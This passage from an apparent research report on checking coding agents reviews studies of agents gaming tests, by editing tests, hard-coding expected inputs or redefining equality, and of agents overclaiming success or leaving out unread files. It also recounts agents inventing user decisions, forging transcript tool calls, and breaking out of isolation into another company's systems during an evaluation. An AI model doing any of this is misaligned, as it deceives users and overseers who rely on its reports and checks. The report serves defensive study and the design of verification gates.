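Even so, the study calls the whole difference between the two scores a "reward hacking gap", which seems too strong. Combining features is harder than implementing them one by one, so an agent that had never seen the visible tests might also do worse on the held-out ones. The study has no such comparison. When the visible tests included combinations of features, the database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement corresponds to about three of them. The C compiler's gap grew by 25 points,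 and the gap hardly changed on several other tasks. Apparently, some agents needed better tests and others couldn't do the work. A gate that checks only the visible score can't distinguish these cases, and it would have admitted the database.

Claude's C Compiler shows that an agent can pass the tests it sees and still fail held-out ones, even with a large test suite and a human supervisor. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler's 186,000 lines against a public suite of over 900 C programs, and the compiler handles all of them correctly. It passed 83.3% of SpecBench's 299 held-out tests. Almost all of its roughly 50 failures were among the 61 tests that contain invalid programs, such as a call with three arguments to a function that takes two. GCC rejects these programs, but Claude's compiler accepts them. The public suite contains only valid programs, so passing it didn't show whether the compiler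 rejects invalid ones. The 83.3% also overstates performance on unseen tests, because 150 of the held-out tests came from the public suite. The compiler passed about two thirds of the other 149.

The gap between visible and hidden success rates can widen as agents run longer. *SpecBench* (Zhao and colleagues) reprints an earlier study in which agents sped up individual graphics-card operations, and a hidden measurement checked whether a whole training run got faster. The gap was 26.4 points after 10 steps and 57.8 after 100.

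### Tests that only a shortcut can pass

SpecBench can't easily distinguish a shortcut from an honest failure. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making the tests contradict the task. A model altered the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 short programming problems. In one version, a single expected value is wrong. In the other, an extra assertion contradicts an existing one, so the same call must return, for example, both 4 and 5. The instructions tell the agent to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is flawed, so the ideal score is zero.

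GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with a contradiction. It passed only 2.9% of the short problems with one wrong value. The agents got their passes in four ways:

- They edited the tests, despite the instruction.
- They recognized the test's input and returned the answer it expected.
- They counted calls, so that the same question got a different answer the second time.
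- They changed what "equal" means. GPT-5 once wrapped an error code in an object that counts as equal to any text, so that two contradictory assertions both passed.

Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

Zhong and colleagues count every pass as cheating. That is hard to dispute when two assertions contradict each other. When a test has a single wrong value, however, the agent may have taken it for a more exact statement of the requirement, since SWE-bench's issue texts often leave out details that the tests demand. The instruction to stop applies only if the agent notices the conflict, which may partly explain why GPT-5 passed more often on the tasks with one wrong value. Whether the agent cheated or misunderstood, the gate admits code that violates the specification.

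Stricter instructions lowered the pass rate much more on the short problems than on the SWE-bench tasks. On short problems whose tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 and o3 passed over 85% under loose instructions. Under the strictest instructions, which told them to stop at a flawed test, GPT-5 passed 1% and o3 33%. On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 went from 66% to 54%.

These models date from 2025, but newer ones still take shortcuts. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) ran 600 impossible coding tasks in September and October 2026. Three of the models it tested produced 264 cheating runs, and the agent clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of these. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers mathematical research and office work as well as coding, also finds that current frontier models are highly prone to cheating.

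### Tests that the agent writes

Suppose a web shop takes a percentage off the price of an order, and an agent writes both the function and its test:

```
def total(prices, percent_off):
    return sum(prices) - percent_off

def test_total():
    expected = total([80, 120], 10)
    assert total([80, 120], 10) == expected
```

Ten percent off 200 euros should leave 180, but the function subtracts 10 euros and returns 190. The test passes because it compares the function with itself, and it would pass for almost any other mistake too.

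The same circularity is harder to spot if the agent runs the function, sees 190 and writes `assert total([80, 120], 10) == 190`, because this looks like an ordinary test. When somebody later corrects the function, the test fails and the gate blocks the repair.

Working out the expected value by hand doesn't always expose the error. For a basket with items at 40 and 60 euros, the right answer is 90, and the faulty function also returns 90. If the agent has misread "10 off" as ten euros instead of 10 percent, it will make the same mistake when it calculates the expected value.

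Having someone else write the tests helps because their mistakes are at least partly independent of the agent's. Suppose an agent misreads one requirement in ten. If another person writes the tests and misreads requirements just as often but independently, both misread at most one requirement in a hundred. If the agent writes the tests from its own misreadings, the tests pass and the error gets through on one requirement in ten.

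In a September 2026 post, Dan Luu, a programmer who publishes experiments with coding agents, looked at what such tests contain. He had Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol implement Zstandard, a compression format, from its public specification. He compared 26 prompts, most of which named a testing technique or tool, and four longer sets of instructions known as skills. He ran each of these 30 conditions 80 times at each of two effort levels and used hidden tests to evaluate the results.

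No condition did much better than the others, and agents with no testing instructions did better than average. Those told to write tests first (test-driven development) produced twice as many tests and did worse than average. Agents mostly wrote their usual tests, whatever technique the prompt named.

Some of the faults Luu found resemble the basket of 40 and 60 euros. A Zstandard decoder has to read certain bits in the reverse of the order the encoder wrote them, and agents often got this wrong. Their tests missed the error because the test data were the same forwards and backwards. The format can also split data into four streams, and some agents tested this with four identical streams, which would not reveal a mix-up between them. Other tests had wrong expected values. Yossi Kreinin, whose comments Luu includes, thinks fixed expected values make this more likely, because it is easy to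 copy the code's output into the test and persuade yourself that it makes sense.

Agents told to check their work a second way often repeated the same error. One prompt asked them to write several implementations and compare the results. Of 160 runs, 135 included some kind of comparison, but in none did the agent write two complete implementations. Where a comparison might have caught a bug, the agents had put the same bug in both versions.

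A short skill that Luu wrote himself scored highest. It tells the agent to list likely mistakes before starting and to choose inputs for which the right and wrong readings give different results. Agents didn't follow it reliably. One run identified the bit order as a risk but still tested it with a palindrome, which is the same in either order.

Luu's descriptions of the individual tests are more useful than the scores, and he himself warns against reading much into the ranking. With 80 runs, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points, so chance alone could reorder many of the 30 conditions. The detailed results also cover only one program and one model.

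Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* measures test writing directly, with 90 tasks from 11 real projects. The agent gets a description of the behaviour to cover and working code that lacks some tests. Its tests must pass on the working code, and every one must fail after the grader removes the code being tested. A model then checks whether the tests cover a list of cases that human experts wrote. The best models score under 45%.

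That figure doesn't mean that most of the agents' tests are wrong, because a submission also fails if it leaves out one required case. The circular test above fails once `total` is deleted, as the removal step requires, so that step wouldn't catch it. The benchmark therefore has to rely mostly on its list of required cases to catch bad tests. Because the code in these tasks already works, the benchmark can't measure how often an agent writes its own bug into a test.

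The most extreme results come from a setting where the agent has only its own tests to guide it. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, had seven models write programs that play five Atari games. Over ten rounds, each model revised its program and the tests that scored it. The researchers then measured the final program in games the model couldn't see.

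All 35 final programs had self-scores of at least 0.70 out of 1, yet 15 scored lower than random play. GPT-5.5 gave its Seaquest program a perfect 1.00, but the program scored 0 points, while random play scores 68.4. The count of 15 slightly exaggerates the failure because six are Pong programs that lost every point, and random play loses nearly every point too. Most of those six still had self-scores above 0.9.

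The problem should be less extreme in ordinary software, which usually has a written requirement, whereas these agents had to discover good play by trial and error. The hidden games also differed slightly from the practice games, for example by sometimes repeating a move, which an agent could hardly have known to test. But allowing only changes that strengthened the tests didn't fix the problem, since an agent can make its tests stricter and still check the wrong thing. Four of six models did worse at Breakout under this rule than with no rule.

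### Tests that the agent can edit

An agent working on a task from SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark built from recent issues, correctly fixed a bug in Conan, a package manager for C and C++. It also edited the unit test that covered the behaviour so that the test matched the agent's implementation. Tripathi's *Your coding agent can cheat on its tests* reports that the benchmark recorded an ordinary pass. Before grading, the benchmark had replaced the edited test with the project's own version, so the edit did not affect any part of the result.

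Tripathi read eight published runs of one agent and found that the agent had edited test files in three of the four that passed. He used a tool he built and promotes, but he also checked those three runs against the actual changes. Eight runs are too few to show how common this is.

He calls the conan edit tampering, and his description of the agent changing a test to confirm its own assumption supports that. But an edited test file isn't suspicious in itself. Developers routinely change tests along with the code, and every task in the original SWE-bench comes from a pull request that did so. Even with the edit, the benchmark scored the conan fix correctly, using tests the agent had not touched.

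If a project without that safeguard runs whatever tests are in the agent's version, the result depends on the edited test. If a developer then merges the whole patch, the edited test stays in the suite and is used to check later changes. Someone who relies on it next month may not know that an agent changed it to fit a particular piece of code.

An agent can also edit a test for a good reason. In one ImpossibleBench task, the altered test required a copied scikit-learn object to have a different class from the original, when it should have the same one. Claude Sonnet 3.7 corrected the test by reversing the assertion and explained why in a comment. The edit still counts as cheating because the agent's instructions were to report the flaw and leave the file alone. A gate would need more than the edit to determine whether the agent or the test was right.

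### Keeping some tests back

Held-out tests are the most general remedy because they don't depend on how the code passed the visible tests. If they cover the relevant behaviour, they expose lookup tables, misreadings shared by the code and the visible tests, and faults hidden by edited tests. Someone other than the agent has to write them, and they must not require anything the specification leaves open.

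In ImpossibleBench, hiding every test brought the cheating rate close to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. SpecBench makes a sensible compromise by showing the agent the tests for individual features and hiding those that combine features.

Held-out tests have to stay hidden, because an agent that sees the details of a failed one can fit its code to that test too. A team can reveal a failed test when the repair is worth losing it as a held-out test, but should then write a replacement.

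Guo and colleagues tried a hidden check that returned only "accept" or "reject" and restored the previous program after a rejection. In Breakout, with the same number of attempts per method, four models averaged 15.4 points with this check and 7.7 with no gate. But a gate that used the agent's own tests and also restored the previous program averaged 13.9, so most of the gain may come from not overwriting good versions. In a separate comparison, five of six models did worse when they also received the hidden check's numerical scores, and one did the same, although results varied widely between runs.

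Agents can also find the fix for a bug in public code. NIST, the US standards institute, found agents on SWE-bench Verified opening newer versions of the libraries they were repairing, in which the developers had already fixed the bug. The agents had internet access so that they could install software. In July 2026 Scale Labs changed its test-writing tasks because models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had begun to look up the original projects' fixes. A company's private code is less exposed, as long as the held-out tests are not in a repository the agent can read.

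### Restoring the tests from a trusted copy

Restoring the original test files before grading, as SWE-bench-Live does, undoes any edits the agent made to them and takes little effort. Everything else that determines what the tests do must also be restored, such as the test runner's configuration, shared setup code and stored snapshots. Otherwise an agent can leave a test untouched but exclude it from the run by editing the configuration.

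Restoring the test files doesn't help against code that recognizes a test's input. ImpossibleBench has a setting in which agents can read the tests but not change them. Read-only access worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly edited tests, but it didn't prevent other shortcuts. Agents also solved about as many of the original tasks as they had with full access, so there is little reason not to make tests read-only.

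A trusted copy can't include tests for a new feature either. If the agent writes those, the gate needs another way to check them.

### Requiring a new test to fail on the old code

A gate can hold an agent's new tests to SWE-bench's fail-to-pass rule: each must fail on the old code and pass on the new.

Suppose the shop's old `total` function ignored discounts and returned 200 for the order of 80 and 120 euros. The circular test passes on the old code, because 200 equals 200, so the gate rejects the test. The test that expects 190 fails on the old code and passes on the new, so the gate accepts it, even though the correct total is 180. The rule can show that a test detects the change, but not that the change is correct.

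The circular test also passes the gate if `total` is a new function, because the test fails on the old code, where `total` doesn't exist. The gate can require the test to fail on an assertion rather than a missing name. For a new function, it could replace the body with one that returns a fixed wrong value and check that the test fails. Planting several plausible faults, as in mutation testing, is stricter.

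The rule has to allow exceptions. When a developer reorganizes code without changing its behavior, a good new test should pass on both the old and new versions.

### Reviewing changes to the tests

A trusted copy of the tests can reject correct code when a requirement changes. Suppose the web shop raises its free-delivery threshold from 50 euros to 60. An existing test checks that an order of exactly 50 euros ships free, so every correct version of the new code now fails. An agent that can't edit the test can either give up or write code that breaks the new rule. A permanent ban on editing tests is therefore unworkable, and teams that try one will probably bypass the gate.

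The team can instead require approval for test edits. The gate runs the old tests on the new code and lists those that fail. For each failure, the agent proposes a change to the test and names the requirement that justifies it. A person checks the change against the requirement, ideally before looking at the code, and the approved test becomes part of the trusted copy. In the delivery example, the reviewer sees that the expected charge for a 50-euro order goes from 0 to 5 euros and checks this against the new price list. Changed expected values, deleted assertions and new skip marks need this kind of check. If the agent has only renamed a function, the reviewer mainly needs to confirm that the expected values haven't changed.

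Having a model do this review saves a person's time, but the model can miss cheating. In ImpossibleBench, two Claude models read the full records of runs that had passed impossible tests. They detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one of the runs, the agent had to make Django's MySQL code prefer a new option name over an outdated one, but the altered test required the opposite. The agent followed the test and called this "backward compatibility". The reviewing model accepted that explanation, even though the change did the opposite of what the task asked.

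Agents also need a way to report that a test is wrong. Zhong and colleagues let them end a run by asking for human intervention. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while performance on the solvable versions dropped fairly little. Claude Opus 4.1's cheating rate changed much less, so a team that offers this option still needs the trusted copy of the tests.

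## How often do agents report success that the record does not support?

In two audits of developers' own sessions, about a third of the "tests pass" claims that the auditors could settle lacked support in the record. Usually the agent had run the tests and then changed the code again. Audits of other success reports give rates from 0.1% to 80%, largely because they count different things.

### Claims that the tests pass

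In October 2026 a development team posted an audit of its own work as issue 104504 in Claude Code's public repository. The team took 357 "tests pass" claims from 150 sessions and compared each with the session log, which contains the commands, exit codes, file changes and times. Cornelißen reports the results:

| Result | Claims | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A matching test run supported the claim | 178 | 50% |
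| No run supported it | 80 | 22% |
| The log contradicted it | 5 | 1% |
| The team could not decide | 92 | 26% |

The four counts add up to 355, two short of the 357 claims. Of the 263 claims that the team could settle, 85 (32%) were unsupported or contradicted. Among all 357, the share could be anywhere from 24% to about 50%, depending on the undecided claims. The team often piped output through `tail` or `head`, which can hide a failing exit code, and this may be one reason so many claims stayed undecided.

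Vinzenz Eiberger, a developer, did a similar audit of two weeks of his own sessions with Claude Code and Codex. He found that 35 of 101 claims were not true when the agent made them.

Most of the faulty claims in both audits rested on a stale run, a test run that finished before the agent's last change to the code. Stale runs accounted for 34 of Eiberger's 35 cases, and for 32 of the 36 unsupported claims that the team examined more closely. A typical one might go like this:

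```
14:02  The agent edits cart.py
14:05  The agent runs pytest: 42 passed, exit code 0
14:07  The agent edits cart.py again
14:08  The agent reports: "All 42 tests pass"
```

The agent did run the tests at 14:05 and reports the right number, but it has since replaced the version of `cart.py` that they tested. If the edit at 14:07 only removed a comment, the tests would still pass. If it renamed a variable and missed one use, the shopping cart may now crash. The log doesn't show which happened, so someone has to run the tests again.

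A stale claim is therefore unsupported but not necessarily false. The two audits measure how often a developer who trusted the message would have accepted an untested version, not how often the code was broken. An execution gate that ties its verdict to a commit avoids this mistake.

Cornelißen also describes a rarer fault, in which the agent misreports a failed run. A user complained that Claude Code had announced "4966/4966 ALL PASSED" when only 4,985 of 4,992 values had passed. The agent had lowered the total to 4,966 and left the seven failures out of the report. This is one user's account, and Anthropic closed the issue as "not planned".

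The team warns that its figures describe only its own sessions. People who run such an audit have probably been misled before, so the rate among other users could be lower.

### Mild and severe cases

Zhang (2026) looked for any kind of exaggerated success in a larger study for Transluce, an AI research organisation. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers about 8,600 real sessions, some from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents. Zhang counted a session as "overselling" if the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete or better verified than the transcript showed.

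| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Zhang gives the rates of severe overselling, and Cornelißen the overall rates. By these figures, the overselling was severe in only about one in twenty of the SWE-chat sessions where it occurred.

In one mild case, an agent added a link to a website's menu. It couldn't see the finished page because the server redirected it to the sign-in screen, but it still listed the link under "Verified working". The user could check the link at a glance.

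A case counted as severe if the agent's behaviour was blatant or had serious consequences. One agent was supposed to interview its user about a design, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. After each one, the agent reasoned that the user had picked a particular option. It then saved the invented decisions in a file that other agents would treat as binding, and the user asked where the answers had come from.

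The severe rate is the more reliable of the two. A model judged every session, and for each severe case a second model argued against the judgement before upholding or rejecting it. Mild cases got no second review. The first model also counted false claims that the agent corrected a few messages later, which raises the rate. But the researchers found it hard to detect agents misleading by omission, so the first model probably missed some cases.

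It isn't clear why the public sessions did so much worse than Transluce's own. The users, tasks and mix of models all differed. Session length alone could produce a gap like this. If 5% of an agent's claims are oversold, independently of each other, the chance that a session contains an oversold claim is 5% with one claim and 34% with eight. Eiberger's 35 out of 101 also comes to 34.7%, but only by coincidence, because he counted claims and Zhang counted sessions.

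### Final reports on difficult jobs

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, gave coding agents 25 large tasks that involved building, extending or improving another agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. The researchers compared the agents' final reports with their transcripts, code and test feedback. These records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on tasks that started from scratch and 3 of 19 on tasks that asked for an improvement to a working agent. All of the contradicted reports claimed completion, though other reports admitted a partial failure.

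The rate of unsupported success reports, nine out of 61 (15%), seems low given how badly the work went, but the coding agents often had no evidence of failure when they wrote their reports. The agents they built from nothing averaged 11.2 out of 100 on held-out cases, and 20 of the 50 attempts scored zero. Eleven of these new agents each scored at least 90 on the two cases their builders could see, but together averaged only 9.9 on the held-out ones. A success report after such a score matches the record, but the record itself is misleading in the same way as a perfect score on visible tests.

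The researchers also found that in 13 of the 33 runs in which a coding agent delivered an extended agent, the extended agent reported results that its own logs or saved data contradicted. One of these agents, meant to keep documentation up to date, declared its run complete and passed every validity check, although it had left four of the five required kinds of output empty on every held-out case. A team that uses a coding agent to produce another agent may therefore have to check both agents' reports.

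### Claims to have read every file

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) presents OverclaimBench, a benchmark in which an agent reviews a collection of files and reports how it scoped the review. The benchmark measures whether the agent opened the files it claims to have read, so its rates don't apply directly to test verdicts.

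Two of the five scenarios involve text: turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief, and checking a set of mathematical proofs. The other three involve code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of cloud infrastructure settings, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release. Every task was feasible, unlike in earlier experiments, which had provoked false reports by breaking tools or removing files. The files in each scenario fit into every model's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

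The researchers ran eight commercial models in their makers' own harnesses and four open-weight models in Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

For each run, a program searched the output of the agent's tools for lines of text that occur in only one of the files. It counted a file as "touched" if even one of that file's unique lines appeared, which is a generous standard for long files. When an agent had missed a file, Claude Opus 4.8 read the agent's final message and saved report and judged whether the agent had admitted the gap, not mentioned it or falsely claimed to have read everything.

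| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Kept silent | Falsely claimed full coverage | Silent or false, as a share of incomplete reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
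| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%). They admitted this in only 152 of those runs. In 409 they claimed a complete review, and in the remaining 213 they didn't mention the gap. The last two groups, which Smyth and colleagues call "misleading", make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews.

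The ranking depends on how seriously one treats omissions. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim but often failed to mention the files it had not read, while Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or made a false claim. The prompt asked how the agent had scoped its review, so it seems fair to count an answer that omits the unread files as misleading, though the omission might be excusable if nobody had asked about coverage.

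The benchmark misses some false claims because its standard is generous. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. Even if the agent then claimed to have read those files in full, the benchmark did not count this as overclaiming.

### What the unread files contained

Each scenario had between one and four planted defects, so the researchers could see what users would have lost by trusting the report.

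| What the agent did | Planted defects missed |
| --- | --- |
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Left files out and kept silent | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Left files out and claimed full coverage | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Left files out and admitted it | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file, presumably because they had read less, not because they made the false claim. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when all the relevant lines had appeared in their tools' output, and only 1.8% when any of those lines were missing.

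The agents that admitted they hadn't read everything missed the most defects, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where defects were harder to find. The factor of 1.8 has the same problem, since it also pools scenarios that differ in difficulty. An admission doesn't improve the review, but the user then knows that someone still has to read the rest.

In a second experiment, with 1,200 more runs, six of the models either had to use subagents or were not allowed to. Subagents are additional agents that the main one starts and gives part of the work. With subagents, more runs touched every file. But when a review with subagents was still incomplete, the report was misleading in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Among the Claude models, that share was higher with subagents than without.

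The researchers designed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and they chose large, nested collections partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. This could have made the benchmark unfair to Claude models, although Opus 5 had the lowest share of misleading reports. More importantly, the rates describe long, tedious reviews chosen for their difficulty, so an agent that has to read three short files would probably do much better.

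### Why the rates don't combine

OverclaimBench alone yields four different rates. False claims occur in 36% of all runs and 53% of incomplete runs. Including silent reports raises these rates to 55% and 80%. All four are correct, but a reader who sees only "80%" could easily mistake it for the share of all reports that mislead.

The audits differ even more from one another:

| Audit | What it counts | Result | Who labelled the cases |
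| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issue 104504 | "Tests pass" claims that the team could settle | 85 of 263 unsupported or contradicted | The team, from its session logs |
| Eiberger | "Tests pass" claims | 35 of 101 untrue when made | AI subagents |
| Zhang | SWE-chat sessions | 34.7% with overselling, 1.8% severe | Claude Opus 5 |
| Wang and colleagues | Coding agents' final reports | 9 of 61 contradicted | AI agents, with review by the researchers |
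| Smyth and colleagues | Reviews that left out a file | 622 of 774 misleading | A program for the files, Claude Opus 4.8 for the wording |

These results can't be meaningfully averaged, because claims, sessions and final reports are different units. The auditors also looked for different faults. Eiberger counted a claim as untrue if the test run was stale, while Wang and colleagues required a contradiction. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, most of the 85 claims from the team's sessions would have passed, since only five contradicted the log.

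The labels are another source of error. Models made at least some of them in four of the five audits, and a model can overlook a false report, as the model reviewers in ImpossibleBench overlooked much of the cheating. Reviewers given an exact list of unread files, as in OverclaimBench, should do better than those who have to find the discrepancy themselves.

Tang and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 coding sessions for misaligned behaviour. According to Smyth and colleagues, inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misaligned episodes found in that search. False reports are therefore a considerable part of what goes wrong, but the percentage doesn't measure how often they happen, because it is a share of episodes rather than sessions. If the search had found 1,000 episodes, about 226 would be inaccurate reports, which could affect at most 1.1% of the sessions. With 10,000 episodes,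 inaccurate reports could affect up to 11% of the sessions.

### What developers measure themselves

AI companies publish system cards with new models to describe their abilities, risks and test results. Some 2026 cards treat false reports of success as a separate problem. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 include scores for "false completion claims". According to the card for Opus 5, the model can pass on a subagent's claims to the user without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic.

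The categories overlap only partly with those of the outside audits. A "false completion claim" requires a claim, so the category might not cover an agent that leaves out three files without saying so. Smyth and colleagues mention no rates from the cards. Even with rates, a comparison between the two companies would raise the same questions about units and labels.

### Lost context, training or intent

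The simplest explanation is that the agent loses track of what it has done. In a long session, the harness may replace older messages with a summary, which may keep "tests passed" but omit a later edit. This explanation fits stale runs well, where the tests passed before the last edit and were not rerun. People make the same mistake, and an instruction to rerun the tests after the last edit might prevent much of it.

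Losing track of unread files doesn't explain the OverclaimBench results so well. The files fit into the context window, and agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. An agent might lose track of one file among many, but it is hard to see how it could fail to notice that it hadn't read most of the material.

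Subagents may explain some of these cases. The program credits the main agent with whatever its subagents read, but the main agent may see only their reports. If a subagent exaggerates, the main agent may repeat the claim in good faith. But this can't explain every case, because Opus 5 appears not to start subagents unless asked and still made 36 false claims. The GPT models also misled in nearly all of their incomplete reviews, even when they weren't allowed to delegate.

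Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is responsible. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the agents' attempts and they learn to produce more of what scores well. A grader that reads only the final report can't distinguish a thorough review from a convincing description of one, so it may reward both, and it could even score an honest admission lower. OpenAI gave this explanation for the false claims an earlier model, o3, made about its own actions.

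The grader may also have been fine and the training tasks too easy. If the agent always finished the work during training, it never had to learn the difference between finishing and saying it had finished. False reports would then appear only later, on a job long enough that it stopped early. Both explanations predict the same false reports, so we can't tell them apart from the benchmark results. That would take an experiment on training, for example comparing models whose graders saw the full transcript with models whose graders did not.

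OpenAI reported that it had reduced o3's false claims by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, which suggests that the fix didn't carry over to tedious but feasible work. This doesn't prove that the training failed, since nobody ran o3 on the same reviews, and admitting that a task is impossible may be a different skill from admitting that one stopped halfway.

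If training favours the appearance of success, agents should overstate their work much more often than they understate it. An agent that merely loses track should sometimes understate its work, for example by reporting that it hasn't run the tests when it has. In all nine contradicted reports in *AgentSWE*, the agent overstated its work. This fits the training explanation, but the researchers were looking for false claims of completion and may not have recorded understatements. An audit that counted both kinds of error would be an easy and useful test.

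An agent's intent is the hardest thing to establish. OverclaimBench deliberately excludes it and measures only whether the agent did the work it reported. A transcript can sometimes show that the agent had the relevant fact in front of it. In one of Zhang's examples, an agent updating a set of integration tests noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then reported the work as complete without mentioning the removal. Only a few lines separated the note from the report, so the agent can't have lost the information. But it may have considered the deletion too minor to report, since the same reasoning described most of the functionality as intact.

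The 1.8% rate of severe overselling does not measure how often agents deliberately deceive. Some of those sessions counted as severe only because the consequences were serious, and an agent can mislead on purpose without writing down that it is doing so.

The clearest evidence that agents sometimes falsify records on purpose comes from an extreme case. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the transcripts and, according to Smyth and colleagues, found clear evidence of forged tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and had tried out ways of tampering with them. Forgetfulness can't explain that, although a hacking exercise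 is very different from ordinary programming. The case also exposes a weakness in all of these audits. They assume the transcript is accurate, so an agent that can write to its own transcript can make an unsupported claim look supported.

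## How can an agent's reported verdict be checked?

A gate can compare the agent's claim with the session log, or it can ignore the claim and rerun the tests on the code the agent delivered. The comparison takes much less work, but a rerun is a better basis for accepting code because the log may be incomplete or wrong. Both methods have trouble catching a common kind of false report, in which the checks passed but the agent claimed more than they showed.

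### What agents get wrong in their reports

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied sessions from SWE-chat in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the error. They could establish what was wrong with 339 claims, which they sorted into four categories and eleven subtypes:

| Category | What was wrong | Claims | Example |
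| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misreported observations (45) | A quantity | 11 | "14" pending to-dos, when there were 10 |
| | An action | 13 | A tooltip counted as added to a button that never got one |
| | The result of a check | 21 | "All clean", based on one line of a code checker's output |
| Misattributed evidence (28) | The source | 3 | Page markup traced to the wrong component |
| | The object | 13 | An edit to a settings list credited to a separate card |
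| | The version | 12 | A fix "already on" a pull request that had merged an hour before |
| Overstated success (235) | Part of the work was missing | 110 | "All changes are in place", with a page's inline add and edit controls unchanged |
| | The code failed under a promised condition | 71 | Database indexes promised for every table, but skipped for some |
| | An intermediate result stood in for proof | 56 | A plugin that "should start normally" after a test with a fake client |
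| Faulty explanations (42) | An unproven cause | 25 | One audio component blamed for silence that others could have caused |
| | A false technical rule | 17 | A message that supposedly never appears in dry runs, but did |

Some claims have more than one label, so the counts add up to more than 339.

Overstated success accounts for 69% of the claims, and often the agent has done real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the project's main repository, while the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a branch in a contributor's fork. The user noticed only because the pull request still showed conflicts.

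At most 33 of the 339 claims involve a wrong check result or a wrong version, the errors that a log of test runs shows most directly. In the developers' own audits, most of the faulty claims rested on stale runs. The difference probably comes from how Yang and colleagues found their cases. Users can see an unresolved conflict, but they won't notice a stale run unless the code breaks. The table is therefore useful for identifying possible errors, but it is a poor guide to how often each one occurs.

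### A model that checks reports

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which gives GPT-6 Astra an agent's complete report and the session record up to that point. The model lists the claims it can check, compares each one with the record, and labels it faithful or unfaithful, with the evidence and a reason. The taxonomy guides the model to look for problems such as evidence from the wrong version, as well as plain contradictions.

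The researchers tested it on 409 reports from randomly chosen sessions, of which two of them had already labelled the claims. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The published rates imply these counts:

| | Unfaithful claims found, out of 484 | False alarms, out of 1,872 faithful claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
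| FaithDetector | 421 (87%) | 42 (2.2%) |
| The same model with the simple question | 289 (60%) | 78 (4.2%) |

The average F1 score over the two labels was 93.06% for FaithDetector and 80.42% for the simple question. About one in five claims was unfaithful overall, compared with one in thirty of those FaithDetector didn't flag.

In one report, an agent claimed that a list had "infinite scroll", when the code loaded more entries only after the user pressed a button. FaithDetector detected this mismatch, which the simple question missed. FaithDetector also raised a false alarm about a file that the installer npm normally creates, because the agent hadn't checked afterwards that the file existed.

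The results are good, but they depend on Yang and colleagues' own labels, which they acknowledge may share errors with the detector. The experiment also doesn't show how much the taxonomy contributed, since the simple question also lacked the detector's other instructions. The researchers recommend using the detector to support human review, not to replace it. They also warn that an agent trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

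### Comparing a claim with the log

For a claim that the tests pass, a program can do most of the comparison without a model. Suppose an agent working on a web shop reports, "All 42 tests pass". The program needs six facts about the test run:

| Fact in the log | Supports the claim | Doesn't support it |
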